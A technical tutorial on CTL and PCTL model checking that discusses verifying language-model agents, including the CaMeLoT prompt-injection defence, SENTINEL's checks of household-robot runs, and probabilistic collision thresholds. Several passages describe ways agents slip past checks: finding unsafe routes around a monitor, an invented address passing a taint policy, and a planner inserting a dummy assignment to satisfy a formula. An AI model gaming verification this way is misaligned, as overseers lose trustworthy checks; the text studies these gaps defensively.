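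They used this to check a 16-bit multiplier that their tools could not handle directly. For each of the divisors 5, 7, 9, 11 and 32, they ran a separate check that kept only the remainders of one input and the output. The product of the five divisors is 110,880, which is more than the 65,536 possible outputs, so the remainders together determine the output. The whole verification took slightly less than 30 minutes on a workstation of the time.

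A universal formula can fail in an abstract model even though the real system satisfies it. Suppose a robot waits for exactly two steps and then crosses, and the modeller merges the two waiting states into one. The merged state has a transition to itself, so AF crossing fails in the abstraction because of a path on which the robot waits forever, which the real robot never does.

For formulas with E, the extra paths can produce a false pass. For example, a robot that its operators can stop only by radio might have three states: driving with the radio working, driving with the radio dead, and stopped. From the first state it can step to any of the three, but once the radio is dead it drives forever. If the modeller leaves out the radio and merges the two driving states, the merged state can still step to stopped. EF stopped is then true in the merged state, and AG EF stopped passes. In the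 original model, both formulas are false once the radio is dead.

The table gives the general rule for formulas that use only one kind of path quantifier, with any negations applied directly to labels.

| The checked model has | Passed, only A | Failed, only A | Passed, only E | Failed, only E |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| every real path, perhaps more | holds | may be a false alarm | may be a false pass | fails |
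| only real paths, perhaps not all | may be a false pass | fails | holds | may be a false alarm |

AG EF stopped mixes the quantifiers, so in general neither its pass nor its failure carries over from either kind of model.

For full CTL, the two models must match more closely. A bisimulation is a relation that pairs states of one model with states of another. Paired states must have the same labels, and for every step from either state, the other must have a step to a state paired with the first one's destination. If every initial state of each model is paired with an initial state of the other, the two models satisfy the same CTL formulas. A checker can compute the largest such relation by starting with all pairs that have equal labels and deleting any pair in which one state has a step the other cannot match. In the radio example, the merged driving state would have to pair with both original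 driving states, but the one with the dead radio cannot match the merged state's step to stopped.

Clarke, Grumberg and Long also identify exact abstractions, which preserve every CTL formula, but in their experience requiring exactness leaves little room for simplification. It is often more practical to replace an existential requirement with a universal one. They recommend this in a footnote on behalf of one of the three, who "prefers systems that will do something useful to those that might". If the radio model also recorded presses of the stop button, AG(button → AX stopped) would correctly fail on the merged model, because a press sometimes has no effect.

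These results compare one model with another, and no theorem guarantees that a model includes everything the physical robot can do. AF ¬crossing passed on the crossing robot because the crossing state has no step to itself, but a real robot whose motor fails will stay in the road. Although the formula is universal, its result does not carry over to the real robot, because the model leaves out this behaviour. If the modeller adds the missing step, the formula fails.

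### Vacuous passes

A formula can also pass vacuously, which means that the situation it was written for never arises. If the alarm in AG(alarm → AF stop) can never sound in the model, perhaps because someone connected the sensor to the wrong variable, the formula is true whatever the robot does. An agent's policy can cause a vacuous pass even when the model has no errors. For example, a crossing robot whose policy is always to hold satisfies every requirement of the form AG(crossing → …) because it never crosses.

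The simplest test is to check EF alarm as well. If EF alarm fails, the alarm is unreachable and the pass is vacuous. MELA, the tool in *Synthesizing Behavioural Models of CPS Using Automata Learning and Statistical Machine Learning* (2026), generates these extra formulas automatically and gives them to NuSMV with the user's requirements.

The usual definition of a vacuous pass covers more than unreachable conditions. A pass is vacuous if some part of the formula could be replaced with anything and the formula would still hold in the model. Consider again the robot that stops only when its battery runs out, and the requirement AG(button → AF stopped). The simple test finds nothing wrong, because EF button is true. But the requirement still passes if "button" is replaced with "true", which gives AG AF stopped. The engineer needs to know that the button has no effect on whether the robot stops.

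When a part of the formula occurs only once, a checker can test whether it matters with a single replacement. It substitutes "true" or "false", whichever makes the formula harder to satisfy, and runs the ordinary check again. In AG(alarm → AF stop), replacing AF stop with "false" gives AG ¬alarm, which passes exactly when the alarm is unreachable. When a part occurs several times, deciding whether it matters is co-NP-complete for CTL, according to a result cited in *LASA* (2025), a paper on hardware properties written with the help of a language model. An efficient general method therefore probably does not exist.

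Vacuous passes are common in practice. In 1997, Beer and colleagues at IBM's research laboratory in Haifa reported that typically 20% of specifications passed vacuously in the first verification runs of a new hardware design. They said that these passes always pointed to a real problem in the design, the specification or the model of the environment. However, Ben-David, Copty and colleagues note in *Vacuity in practice* that, according to other studies, engineers do not regard every detected vacuity as a problem. They add that some definitions of vacuity require slow algorithms, so a user may wait a long time for a warning of no interest. The IBM figure also comes from chip design, and the rate may differ for robots or software agents. But the EF test adds only one short formula to check, so there is little reason to omit it.

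A vacuity test does not detect every weak requirement. The first specification for the 16-bit multiplier required the multiplier to eventually report either the correct product or an overflow, so one that always reported an overflow would have satisfied the specification. Clarke, Grumberg and Long noticed this and added two formulas stating when an overflow must and must not occur.

Commercial model checkers now include vacuity checks as standard, according to *Bounded Loops* (2026), but the software that runs language-model agents has no equivalent. A handwritten test or command usually determines whether the agent's work is acceptable, and nothing checks whether that test could have failed. Researchers have started to adapt vacuity checks to learned behaviour. *Satisfaction Is Not Explanation* (2026) uses a version of LTL for finite runs to measure vacuity for whole policies trained to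 satisfy temporal-logic requirements.

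## Checking software agents with CTL

A CTL check needs a finite model, and nobody has a usable one of a large language model, the kind of program that now drives many software agents. People who want to check such an agent therefore model something smaller, either the plan that the language model has written, a set of its recorded runs, or the ordinary software that passes tasks between agents. For an older kind of agent, they model the rules that turn beliefs into decisions. What a passed check proves depends heavily on which of these was modeled.

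### Checking a plan before it runs

A plan is easiest to check when the agent writes it as a program. *CaMeLoT* (Nikolaou, Eckhoff and colleagues, 2026) builds on CaMeL, a Google DeepMind defence against prompt injection. In a prompt injection attack, someone hides instructions in text the agent will read, such as an email. In CaMeL, one language model receives only trusted input, such as the user's request, and writes a plan in a restricted form of Python. A second model extracts facts from the untrusted text but cannot call tools, the functions that send messages or move money. CaMeL checks each tool call when the plan makes it, so it has no natural way to enforce a requirement on the whole plan, such as "every ticket the agent opens must eventually be resolved or escalated".

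CaMeLoT adds a check before the plan runs. It converts the plan's Python code into a transition system whose states are points in the program. Each state's labels record which tool the plan calls at that point, which tools it has already called, and where each argument came from. The model checker nuXmv then checks the transition system against the CTL policies.

One example in the paper is a three-line plan that reads the messages in a channel, has the second model extract Bob's email address from them, and sends "Meeting at 3pm" to that address. The resulting state model has five states in a row: a start, one state for each line, and an end. The policy is AG(call_send_direct_message → recipient_trusted). The plan violates it because the address comes from text that an attacker could have written, so the recipient has the label "tainted" in the fourth state. nuXmv returns the path to that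 state.

CaMeLoT prompts the planning model to rewrite the plan, giving it the violated policy, a simplified account of this path and some general instructions. This repeats until a plan passes or the attempts run out. The paper does not show the repaired plan, but the policy allows few repairs. Any address the second model extracts is tainted, while text the planner writes directly into the plan counts as trusted. If the user gave Bob's address in the request, the planner can copy it. If not, an address the planner made up would also pass, because the label records where a value came from, not whether it is correct.

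Rewriting a plan until it passes also risks producing one that is unsafe in a way the policy doesn't cover. *Toward Safe LLM Agents* (Dantas, Nowroozi and colleagues, 2026), a survey of 38 studies, describes an experiment in which a monitor stopped 94% of unsafe actions, yet in most settings the agents finished under 5% of their tasks correctly and without a violation. The agents had found other unsafe routes. The monitor blocked single actions during the run. A policy on the whole plan should do better, but only if it also covers the other routes.

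### What CaMeLoT's model leaves out

CaMeLoT ignores the conditions in a plan. It treats an "if" as a free choice between two branches, and a loop as a free choice, on every round, between continuing and leaving. The model contains all the real paths of the plan and usually some extra ones. If a formula quantifies only over all paths and holds for the model, it also holds for the plan, but a formula that contains an E may hold for the model and not for the plan.

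Besides fixed policies, CaMeLoT can check requirements that it extracts from the user's request, using ten formula templates. Eight use only the path quantifier A, including "b only after a", "never b after a" and "no tools except these". A pass on any of these eight is reliable as far as control flow is concerned. The other two use E. They are EF call_a (some run calls a) and AG(call_a → EF call_b) (after a, calling b remains possible).

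The EF templates can catch a forgotten step but not a step in the wrong branch. In the paper's example of the second template, a user wants the agent to look through recent transactions and change a password if something looks suspicious. CaMeLoT produces AG(call_get_most_recent_transactions → EF call_update_password). If the planner gets the condition backwards and changes the password only when nothing looks suspicious, the formula still passes, because the model contains both branches whatever the condition is. It would also pass if the condition could never be true. A failure of EF call_a is reliable, however, because it means that no branch contains the call.

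For formulas with AF, the extra paths cause false alarms instead. A plan to write to each of three colleagues always ends, but in the model its loop can run forever. The paper's formula for termination, AF done, therefore fails unless the tool unrolls the loop or adds a fairness constraint. A false alarm usually leads to one unnecessary rewrite.

Nikolaou and colleagues remark that a linear temporal logic would have been enough for the examples in their paper. That is true of their security policies, which all use only A. It is not true of the password formula, because no LTL formula can require that an option stay open. So what CTL adds in CaMeLoT is exactly the kind of formula whose pass the model cannot support. (Other work on agents is often vague about which logic it needs. Dantas and colleagues list a system called AgentVerify and three other model-checking studies under a single heading,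 for "LTL/CTL properties".)

### How CaMeLoT performed

Nikolaou and colleagues first measured how much of CaMeL's protection they could reproduce by checking plans before they run. They could express 22 of 28 CaMeL policies in CTL. The other six depend on facts that exist only while the plan is running, such as who can read a shared file at that moment. They then ran both systems on the 97 user tasks in AgentDojo, a benchmark for agents that use tools, with Claude Haiku 4.5 as the planner.

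| Suite | Both allow | Both block | Only CaMeLoT allows | Only CaMeL allows | Both allow, but the task fails |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Slack | 6 | 6 | 4 | 0 | 5 |
| Banking | 5 | 6 | 2 | 1 | 2 |
| Travel | 9 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 10 |
| Workspace | 22 | 5 | 2 | 6 | 5 |
| Total | 42 | 17 | 9 | 7 | 22 |

The two systems agreed on 59 of the 75 tasks that remained after excluding the 22 that failed. They disagreed mostly because CaMeL blocked a plan over a fact known only at run time. Only CaMeL allowed six of the Workspace tasks, probably because CaMeLoT marks a value as tainted whenever it cannot determine in advance whether it is, and could only partly reproduce CaMeL's marking for 13 of the 14 Workspace functions.

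This experiment contained no prompt injections, so all the blocked plans came from ordinary requests. Those plans broke the policies, but plan repair, which was almost entirely switched off, might have fixed some of them. The table measures agreement and lost work, not how many attacks CaMeLoT would stop.

In a second experiment, they wrote seven policies for an agent that handles alerts in a security operations centre and may disconnect computers from the network. They also wrote one safe plan and seven unsafe variants, each of which broke one policy. CaMeLoT rejected all seven variants, while a simplified version of CaMeL rejected one. Because they built each variant to break an existing formula, the perfect score shows that the translation and the checker work, but it doesn't show whether the formulas cover what can go wrong in a real centre. In a follow-up, Claude Haiku wrote the plans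 itself from requests designed to mislead it, including one from a user in a hurry who told it to skip the approval. CaMeLoT rejected all four of the bad plans reported.

Some of the formulas are weaker than their descriptions. "Human approval before strong action" becomes AG(strong_action → request_ir_approval_called), with the three strong actions written out in place of strong_action. The label request_ir_approval_called becomes true once the agent asks for approval, whether or not a human grants it. The plan used as the safe example asks for approval and disconnects the computer on the next line, without checking the answer. The approval tool might stop the plan after a refusal, but the model treats tools as black boxes, so the check does not establish this.

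Another policy forbids disconnecting the computer immediately after scanning attachments: AG(call_scan_attachments → AX ¬call_isolate_host). CaMeLoT gives each plain assignment its own state, so a planner could apparently satisfy the formula by writing x = 1 between the two calls. A model instructed to make the check pass might do this.

### Checking sampled runs

A household robot's plan can look safe and still lead to an accident. In *SENTINEL*, Zhan, Wang and colleagues (2025) describe a simulated robot that picked up a wine bottle and then opened an overhead cabinet. Neither step looks unsafe in the plan, but the robot was still holding the bottle when it opened the cabinet, which caused a collision. To find such cases, they also check what happens when the plan runs.

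Zhan and colleagues give the agent the same task five times in a simulator. The runs differ because a language model's output varies, and SENTINEL merges them into a tree that branches wherever two runs diverge. It then evaluates CTL formulas such as "a lit candle is never close to anything flammable" on the tree. Because "on all paths" means on all the sampled runs, a pass shows only that the agent satisfied the formula in five tests, and Zhan and colleagues state that their method gives no formal guarantee.

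Five clean runs can be weak evidence that an agent is safe. If an agent causes a hazard in one run out of ten, and the runs are independent, all five are clean with probability 0.9⁵, or about 59%. The crossing robot, if it always goes at once, avoids a collision in all five missions about 99% of the time.

CaMeLoT's model includes every path of the plan and some that cannot happen, so a failure may be a false alarm. SENTINEL's tree includes only paths that occurred in the simulator, so it can miss violations on other paths, but a safety violation it finds, such as a candle next to a towel, did occur in the simulator. Liveness failures in SENTINEL can still be false alarms. If a run ends with the oven on, the formula "whenever the oven is on, it is eventually turned off" fails on the finite tree, although the robot might have turned the oven off one step later.

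Zhan and colleagues write that E could express reachability requirements, but the checker they implemented uses only A. For the requirements they list, checking the tree therefore gives the same verdicts as checking each run separately with LTL. The benefit of the tree is that checking it is faster. With 100 runs, it took 0.82 seconds on average, compared with 18 seconds for the separate checks.

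With GPT-5.5 controlling the agent, 67.3% of test runs had no violations, and 51.7% were both safe and successful. The same model had scored 89.9% on safety in an earlier stage that checked only plans, though that stage used different tasks and a different simulator. Zhan and colleagues also tried having a language model judge the runs instead of checking them against formulas. The judge labelled 95% of the safe runs correctly but missed nearly 83% of the unsafe ones, either by calling them safe or by flagging the wrong problem. Giving the agent SENTINEL's counterexamples so that it could revise its behaviour raised the share of safe runs by 10.8 percentage points, compared with 5.2 points for the judge's comments.

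### Requirements for the software around the agents

Much of an agent system is ordinary code that splits up a request, hands the parts to other agents or tools, and collects the results. This code has a manageable number of states, so it suits CTL better than the language models it connects. *Formalizing the Safety, Security, and Functional Properties of Agentic AI Systems* (Allegrini, Shreekumar and Celik, 2025) proposes 30 temporal properties for such code. Sixteen concern the host agent, which talks to the user and delegates the work, and fourteen concern the progress of a single sub-task from "created" to "completed", "error" or "canceled".

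Most of the properties have familiar forms. One requires that every user request eventually gets a response, written AG(request → AF response). Others require that the host never calls an outside tool or agent that has not passed validation, that no sub-task starts before the sub-tasks it depends on have finished, and that a sub-task that enters "error" stays there. Allegrini and colleagues assume that the validation module works correctly, so verifying the validation property would prove that the host calls only validated tools, but not that those tools are safe.

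They report no model-checking run and leave deriving the models from code and checking them to future work. A run would probably change the list of properties. One property requires every sub-task in the state "dispatching" to eventually reach "in progress", and another requires a canceled sub-task to stay canceled. If a user can cancel a sub-task while the host is dispatching it, both properties cannot hold, and a checker would quickly return that path as a counterexample.

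Another property is described as meaning that a reply to the user is "always possible", but its formula, EF response, only requires that a reply be reachable from the initial state. A host that could have replied at the start but has since deadlocked still satisfies it. "Always possible" needs AG EF response. The formula as written is still useful as a vacuity test for the first property, because it normally fails in a model where no request ever arrives.

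### Verifying decisions given beliefs

Before language models, researchers built many agents on the belief-desire-intention pattern. Such an agent stores its beliefs, its goals and the plans it has committed to as explicit data, and chooses actions by rules that a programmer wrote. A checker can read all of this, but it cannot do the same for a language model.

Dennis, Fisher and colleagues (2016), in *Practical Verification of Decision-Making in Agent-Based Autonomous Systems*, verify these agents' decisions rather than the outcomes, because nobody can model the physical world completely. A sensor may be wrong, and a correct action may still turn out badly, but one can examine the decision-making program exhaustively. Their checker runs the program itself and, whenever the agent looks at its surroundings, tries the different things the agent might perceive. The requirements are in a linear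 temporal logic with added operators for what the agent believes, wants and does.

For the crossing robot, the outcome requirement AG ¬collision fails and will continue to fail. The corresponding requirement on decisions, written in CTL with a label for the belief, is AG(go → believes_clear), which means that the robot never sets out unless it believes the road is clear. A programmer can make this true, and a checker can prove it without any numbers about traffic. A checker that tries every combination of perceptions may include some that never occur, such as a green signal together with a siren that always turns it red, but for a universal requirement this can only cause false alarms.

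The proof does not establish that the belief is true. If the camera misses grey cars at dusk, the robot can believe that the road is clear, set out and be hit without violating the requirement. The proof also does not cover what happens after the decision. In the running example, a crossing ends in a collision with probability 0.002, and verifying the decision to go does not change this probability. Someone must show separately that the sensors are accurate enough and that the actions have their intended effects, and the natural requirements for both are probabilistic.

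Still, the division is useful after an accident. If the decision rules have been verified, investigators can concentrate on the sensors, the motors and the requirement itself.

### From English to formulas

All these checks require a formula, and most people who know what an agent should do cannot write one. A language model can write it for them, but the formula may contain syntax errors or express the wrong requirement.

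CaMeLoT's templates are designed to prevent invalid formulas. Instead of writing CTL, the language model picks a template, such as "enables" with a trigger and a target, and fills in the names of tools. Ordinary code then rejects unknown names and produces the formula. To test whether the templates were necessary, Nikolaou and colleagues asked four language models to write CTL directly for the 97 AgentDojo tasks. GPT-4.1 nano produced entirely valid formulas for only 12 tasks, mostly because it invented names that did not exist in the model being checked. Claude Haiku 4.5 succeeded on 96 tasks without the templates and all 97 with them, so the gain in validity is small for a good model.

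It is harder to measure whether the formula means what the user meant. Haiku identified exactly the right set of required actions in 85 of the 97 tasks, but this tests only which tools the user wanted called, not the conditions or the order. In 20 further cases, the extracted formulas all matched handwritten ones, but the researchers had written the cases to suit the templates. Extraction can lose a condition, as in the password example, where the user said "if something looks suspicious" and the formula leaves this out.

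Zhan and colleagues tested whether language models could translate household safety rules from English into LTL formulas with the correct meaning. They used automata to check whether each formula was logically equivalent to a reference formula. DeepSeek-V3.1 was right 84.5% of the time, Claude Opus 4.7 76.4% and GPT-5.5 71.4%. None of the three made syntax errors, so a syntax check would not have caught any of their mistakes. The small model Llama 3.1 8B was right 1.2% of the time.

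GPT-5 got 99.3% of the ordering rules right, such as "if the stove is on, it must eventually be turned off", but only 36.7% of the invariants. Flat prohibitions were fairly easy, while conditional ones, such as "if the stove is on, there must be no paper nearby", were much harder. This weakness matters because conditional invariants are probably the most common kind of safety rule.

Dantas and colleagues report even lower figures for translation into PDDL, a language for describing planning problems. On one benchmark, only 24.8% to 34.2% of the translations were semantically correct. These figures do not apply directly to single CTL formulas, because PDDL is not a temporal logic and a translation has to get a whole problem right, with its objects, starting state and goal. They still support the survey's conclusion that specification is the bottleneck.

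Specialists make mistakes of this kind too. In an appendix, Zhan and colleagues explain the operator AX with the formula AX(kitchen → living_room), and say that it is true because the robot is in the kitchen and then immediately in the living room. But both labels in that formula refer to the *same* next state, so it means that after one step the robot is either not in the kitchen or also in the living room. The formula for what they describe is AG(kitchen → AX living_room). Both formulas are true in their example, so running the checker on it would not reveal the difference. On a run from the hall to the living room, the kitchen and then the bathroom, the first formula is true and the second is false.

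## Stating probabilistic requirements in PCTL

PCTL replaces CTL's path quantifiers A and E with an operator P that carries a bound on probability. For example, P≥0.99[G ¬collision] means that the probability that the robot never collides is at least 0.99.

A Markov chain is the simplest model for such formulas. The crossing robot can be modelled as one when it follows its standard policy. At each step at the kerb, it sets out with probability 0.5. A crossing ends in arrival with probability 0.98 and in a collision with probability 0.002.

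### Syntax and semantics

PCTL has state formulas and path formulas, like CTL. Katoen (2018), in *Modeling and Verification of Probabilistic Systems*, gives this grammar, with Φ for a state formula and φ for a path formula:

- Φ is one of: true, a label a, ¬Φ, Φ₁ ∧ Φ₂, P_J[φ].
- φ is one of: XΦ, Φ₁ U Φ₂, Φ₁ U≤n Φ₂.

J is an interval of probabilities, usually written as a bound, so P≥0.99 means that J is the interval from 0.99 to 1. A state satisfies P_J[φ] if the paths that start there and satisfy φ have a total probability in J. A path satisfies Φ₁ U≤n Φ₂ ("bounded until") if it reaches a state that satisfies Φ₂ after at most n steps and every earlier state satisfies Φ₁. The rest of the grammar means the same as in CTL.

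F Φ is again short for true U Φ, and F≤n Φ for true U≤n Φ. The grammar has no negation for path formulas, so G is defined indirectly, with P≥p[G Φ] short for P≤1−p[F ¬Φ]. For example, P≥0.99[G ¬collision] is the same requirement as P≤0.01[F collision].

Every path formula in this grammar has a well-defined probability. The first step of a path determines whether it satisfies an X formula. The first n steps determine whether it satisfies a U≤n formula, so the formula's probability is the sum of the probabilities of finitely many initial path segments. The probability of a U formula is the limit of the U≤n probabilities as n grows. For example, the crossing robot collides within two steps with probability 0.001, within three with 0.0015 and within four with about 0.00176, and these probabilities approach 0.00204, the probability of F collision.

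The P operator applies only to path formulas, so P≥0.99[¬collision] is not legal. ¬collision is a state formula, which is either true or false in any state. Only the steps that follow are random, so the writer has to specify which of them the requirement covers, for example all of them (G) or the next ten (G≤10). The richer logic PCTL* accepts P≥0.99[¬collision], but it evaluates ¬collision only in the current state, so the probability is always 0 or 1.

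Negated PCTL formulas are easy to misread. The formula ¬P≥0.99[F arrived] means that the probability of the robot arriving is below 0.99. The stronger claim, that the probability of it never arriving is at least 0.99, is written P≥0.99[G ¬arrived]. If the robot arrives with probability 0.6, the first formula is true and the second is false.

The other concerns "and". The formula P≥0.99[G ¬collision] ∧ P≥0.99[F≤10 arrived] limits each kind of failure separately. A robot that collides on 1% of its runs and is late on a different 1% passes, although only 98% of its runs are both safe and on time. An engineer who wants 99% of runs to be both should write P≥0.99[¬collision U≤10 arrived]. The crossing robot satisfies this too, with a probability of about 0.995.

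### Thresholds and queries

A threshold formula is true or false in each state. Many tools also accept a query, P=?[φ], which returns the probability. P=?[F collision] returns about 0.00204 for the crossing robot. A query is not a PCTL formula and cannot go inside one, since "0.00204 and the signal is green" has no truth value. *Mission Specification Patterns for Mobile Robots* (Menghi, Tsigkanos and colleagues, 2024) notes that tools usually introduce such queries only informally, and it extends the grammar of its own target logic to include them.

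The number is more informative than a yes or no because it shows that the crossing robot's risk is about a fifth of what P≥0.99[G ¬collision] allows and about twice what P≥0.999[G ¬collision] allows. *Probabilistic Model Checking for Safety and Performance Guarantees* (Parker, 2019) says the usual focus is on numerical results, which are used to study trends and look for flaws. But a query returns no pass or fail verdict. If the requirement is supposed to decide whether the robot may go on the road, somebody should set the threshold before running the query. Otherwise, they may be tempted to choose one that the robot happens to meet.

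The threshold in P≥0.99 limits how often the modelled robot may collide. It does not measure how confident we should be in the model or in a check based on it.

### Thresholds of 0 and 1 compared with CTL

P≥1 looks like another way of writing A, and P>0 like another way of writing E. For some operators they are, and for others they are not:

| PCTL | CTL | Relation on Markov chains |
|---|---|---|
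| P≥1[X a] | AX a | equivalent |
| P>0[X a] | EX a | equivalent |
| P≥1[G a] | AG a | equivalent |
| P>0[F a] | EF a | equivalent |
| P≥1[F a] | AF a | PCTL weaker |
| P>0[G a] | EG a | PCTL stronger |

The PCTL formula P>0 [F collision] is equivalent to the CTL formula EF collision. If some path reaches a collision, it does so after finitely many steps, each with positive probability. The product of these probabilities is positive, and every path that begins with these steps contains the collision, so the collision has positive probability. A robot therefore avoids collisions with probability 1 only if no collision is possible.

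Checking an absolute invariant gives the same result whether it is written in CTL, as AG ¬(red ∧ go), or in PCTL, as P≥1[G ¬(red ∧ go)]. CTL is more convenient because it needs no probabilities.

The argument does not hold for AF, because the paths that violate F a, those that never reach a, can have a total probability of 0. For the crossing robot, P≥1[F(arrived ∨ collision)] therefore holds although AF(arrived ∨ collision) fails. Conversely, an EG formula can hold when its P>0 counterpart fails. EG waiting is true at the kerb, but P>0[G waiting] is false because the endless wait has probability 0. The two can also agree, as EG ¬collision and P>0[G ¬collision] do. Both are true because the paths on which the robot arrives have a positive probability.

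Whether to ignore the endless wait depends on where the 0.5 probability of setting out comes from. If the robot's software chooses at random at every step, the endless wait can be ignored. If 0.5 is the modeller's guess at how often the robot finds a gap in the traffic, the real robot might have a frozen camera and never find one. P≥1[F(arrived ∨ collision)] would still pass, because the model gives waiting forever probability zero.

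CTL users get the same effect with fairness constraints. A 2011 version of Katoen's lectures includes the theorem that, on a finite Markov chain, P≥1[F a] holds exactly when AF a holds on all fair paths. Here, a path is fair if, whenever it visits a state infinitely often, it also visits each of that state's direct successors infinitely often. For the crossing robot, this fairness condition has the same effect as the two constraints on the CTL check. PCTL needs no fairness constraints because the unfair paths have total probability 0.

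On a finite chain, the exact transition probabilities don't affect whether P≥1[F a] holds, as long as they are positive. Katoen gives an equivalent CTL formula, A[(EF a) W a], which means that on every path a stays reachable until it happens. When a finite chain satisfies this formula, the probability of reaching a within some fixed number of steps has a positive lower bound until a happens, so the probability of repeatedly missing a tends to zero.

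On an infinite chain, the values of the transition probabilities can affect whether a state is reached with probability 1. Suppose a robot on an endless line moves away from its dock with probability p at each step and towards it otherwise. If p is at most 1/2, the robot reaches the dock with probability 1. If p is larger, it has a positive probability of never reaching it. CTL cannot distinguish the two cases because the possible steps are the same, so no CTL formula is equivalent to P≥1[F a] on every chain. Conversely, no PCTL formula with only the thresholds 0 and 1 is equivalent to AF a.

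PCTL can also express a property that CTL cannot. Suppose the docking robot leaves on its last errand with probability 0.1 at each step. The formula P≥1[F P≥1[G docked]] is true because the robot eventually comes back and shuts down with probability 1. By another result in the 2011 lectures, this formula holds on a finite chain exactly when the LTL property FG docked has probability 1. The corresponding CTL formula, AF AG docked, fails on this robot.

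The recoverability requirement AG EF stopped becomes P≥1[G P>0[F stopped]]. On a finite chain, if stopping always remains possible, the robot visits a stopped state infinitely often with probability 1. A chain therefore cannot represent a robot that always could stop but never does. If the step to "stopped" has probability 0, it is not a possible step; otherwise, the robot eventually takes it. To describe an option that an agent keeps open without using, the modeller needs an MDP, which keeps the agent's choices in the model.

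### Choosing a threshold and a horizon

The crossing robot eventually sets out with probability 1, and if it ends up back at the kerb, it tries again. Its collision risk per mission is therefore the fraction of crossings that end in a collision among those that don't end back at the kerb, which is 0.002/(0.98 + 0.002), or about 0.00204. The probability of never colliding is about 0.998, so P≥0.99[G ¬collision] holds and P≥0.999[G ¬collision] fails.

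A threshold of 0.99 covers only one mission, but a delivery robot may cross the road several times a day. If the missions are independent and each has collision probability q, the probability of at least one collision in N missions is 1 − (1 − q)ᴺ. The table compares the crossing robot with one that only just meets the 0.99 threshold.

| Missions | Crossing robot (q = 0.00204) | Robot at the limit (q = 0.01) |
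|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.2% | 1% |
| 10 | 2% | 10% |
| 100 | 18% | 63% |
| 1,000 | 87% | 99.996% |

It is better to start from the total risk that people will accept and work back. Suppose the limit is a 1% chance of any collision in 1,000 missions. If q is the chance of a collision in one mission, then (1 − q)¹⁰⁰⁰ must be at least 0.99, so q can be at most 1 − 0.99^(1/1000), or about 1 in 100,000. The requirement for a single mission becomes P≥0.99999[G ¬collision], and the crossing robot's risk is about 200 times too high. The same calculation applies to ten robots that make a hundred crossings each.

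Dividing the total risk by the number of missions gives almost the same answer, 0.01/1,000 = 0.00001. This per-mission limit keeps the total risk at or below 0.01 even when the missions are not independent, because the probability of at least one collision is never greater than the sum of the missions' individual collision probabilities.

Another approach is to put all the missions in one model by replacing the loop at "arrived" with a step back to "waiting", so that each arrival starts a new mission. But then the probability of eventually colliding, with no time bound, is 1. With probability 1, a finite chain ends up in a group of states that it cannot leave and visits all of them infinitely often, and the only such group in this model is the collision state. P≥p[G ¬collision] therefore fails for every p above 0. It would also fail for a robot that is a million times safer, so the formula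 cannot help anyone choose which robot to deploy.

A requirement on a system that runs indefinitely therefore needs a horizon, which can be a bound on the number of steps, as in P≥0.99[G≤4000 ¬collision]. In the model with repeated missions, a mission takes about four steps on average, including the step back to the start, so this bound covers roughly 1,000 missions.

Short horizons can make a robot look safer than it is. With a single mission, the crossing robot's collision risk over two steps is exactly 0.001, so it satisfies P≥0.999[G≤2 ¬collision] but would fail if ≥ were replaced by >. It fails P≥0.999[G≤3 ¬collision], which covers one more step. A robot that waited longer at the kerb would do better on both formulas without crossing any more safely. Requiring arrival as well, as in P≥0.99[¬collision U≤10 arrived], removes the advantage of waiting.

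The modeller also has to know how long a step is. Ye and Woodcock (2024), in *RoboCertProb*, translate diagrams of robot controllers into Markov models, where a single transition in the diagram often becomes several steps. In their example, a robot moves left or right at random along a line until it gets stuck. Starting up takes two steps in the model and each random move takes five, so one of their sample formulas, P≤0.1[F≤10 stuck] in simplified notation, covers less than two full moves. They conclude that engineers should not use step bounds in specifications for these models. The operator X is unreliable for the same reason. The robot's first real state is "Move", but "the next state is Move" is false at the start because the translation inserts an intermediate state.

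That advice is sound for a model whose steps have no fixed length, but dropping horizons altogether would leave the problem of repeated missions unsolved. A modeller can instead add a mission counter, or a clock that advances by the same amount at every step, and state the bound in terms of its value.

### Nested formulas

Since P≥0.99[…] is a state formula, it can go inside another formula. For a robot that makes one crossing after another, a useful example is

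P≥1[G(start → P≥0.99[¬collision U arrived])]

where "start" marks the states in which a mission begins. The inner formula is true in a state from which the robot arrives safely with probability at least 0.99. The outer part requires this of every reachable start state. With "start" on the waiting state, the crossing robot satisfies the formula, because from the kerb it always has a 0.998 chance of arriving safely.

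Over repeated missions, the same robot fails P≥0.99[G ¬collision], because it eventually collides. This formula limits the risk over the robot's whole life, while the nested formula limits it for each mission separately. A robot can therefore satisfy the nested formula and still have an 87% risk of collision over 1,000 missions, or a near-certain collision if it only just meets the threshold. People who read "at all times, the robot arrives safely with probability 0.99" may not notice that the risk accumulates.

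The nested formula can also be the stricter one. Suppose a robot makes a single mission, with a 0.01 probability that it takes place at night. The robot collides with probability 0.001 by day and 0.2 at night. The overall risk is 0.99 × 0.001 + 0.01 × 0.2, or about 0.003, so P≥0.99[G ¬collision] holds in the state before day or night is settled. If the day and night missions have separate start states, the nested formula fails, because from the night start the robot arrives safely with probability at most 0.8. The nested formula is stricter here because it does not average good and bad situations, as the single bound does. But if the modeller merges the two start states and averages their collision probabilities, the nested formula holds too.

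A requirement that applies whenever a trigger occurs needs an outer P≥1[G …], which is easy to forget. Parker gives the sample formula trigger → P≥0.999[F≤20 deploy], which means that if the trigger holds now, deployment follows within 20 steps with probability at least 0.999. A checker normally evaluates a requirement in the initial state, where the trigger may well be false, and Parker's formula is then true whatever happens later. The formula P≥1[G(trigger → P≥0.999[F≤20 deploy])] also covers later triggers. The care robot's requirement has the same form, with "fall" and "call" in place of "trigger" and "deploy".

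Nesting also changes what counts as success, as an example from Katoen shows. P≥0.92[¬illegal U goal] requires the system to reach a goal state with probability at least 0.92 without passing through an illegal one. Replacing U with U≤137 adds a deadline. The nested version, P≥0.92[¬illegal U≤137 P≥1[G≤31 goal]], requires the system to reach a state from which it is certain to stay in the goal for the next 31 steps, so reaching the goal and happening to stay there is not enough.

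Suppose a robot moves back and forth between its charger and a field forever, and at each step at the charger it leaves with probability 0.1. With probability 1, it will eventually stay at the charger for 31 steps in a row, because each visit has about a 4% chance of lasting that long. But P≥1[F P≥1[G≤31 at_charger]] is false, because it requires the robot to reach a state that guarantees such a stay, and no state does, since the robot might leave the charger at any step.

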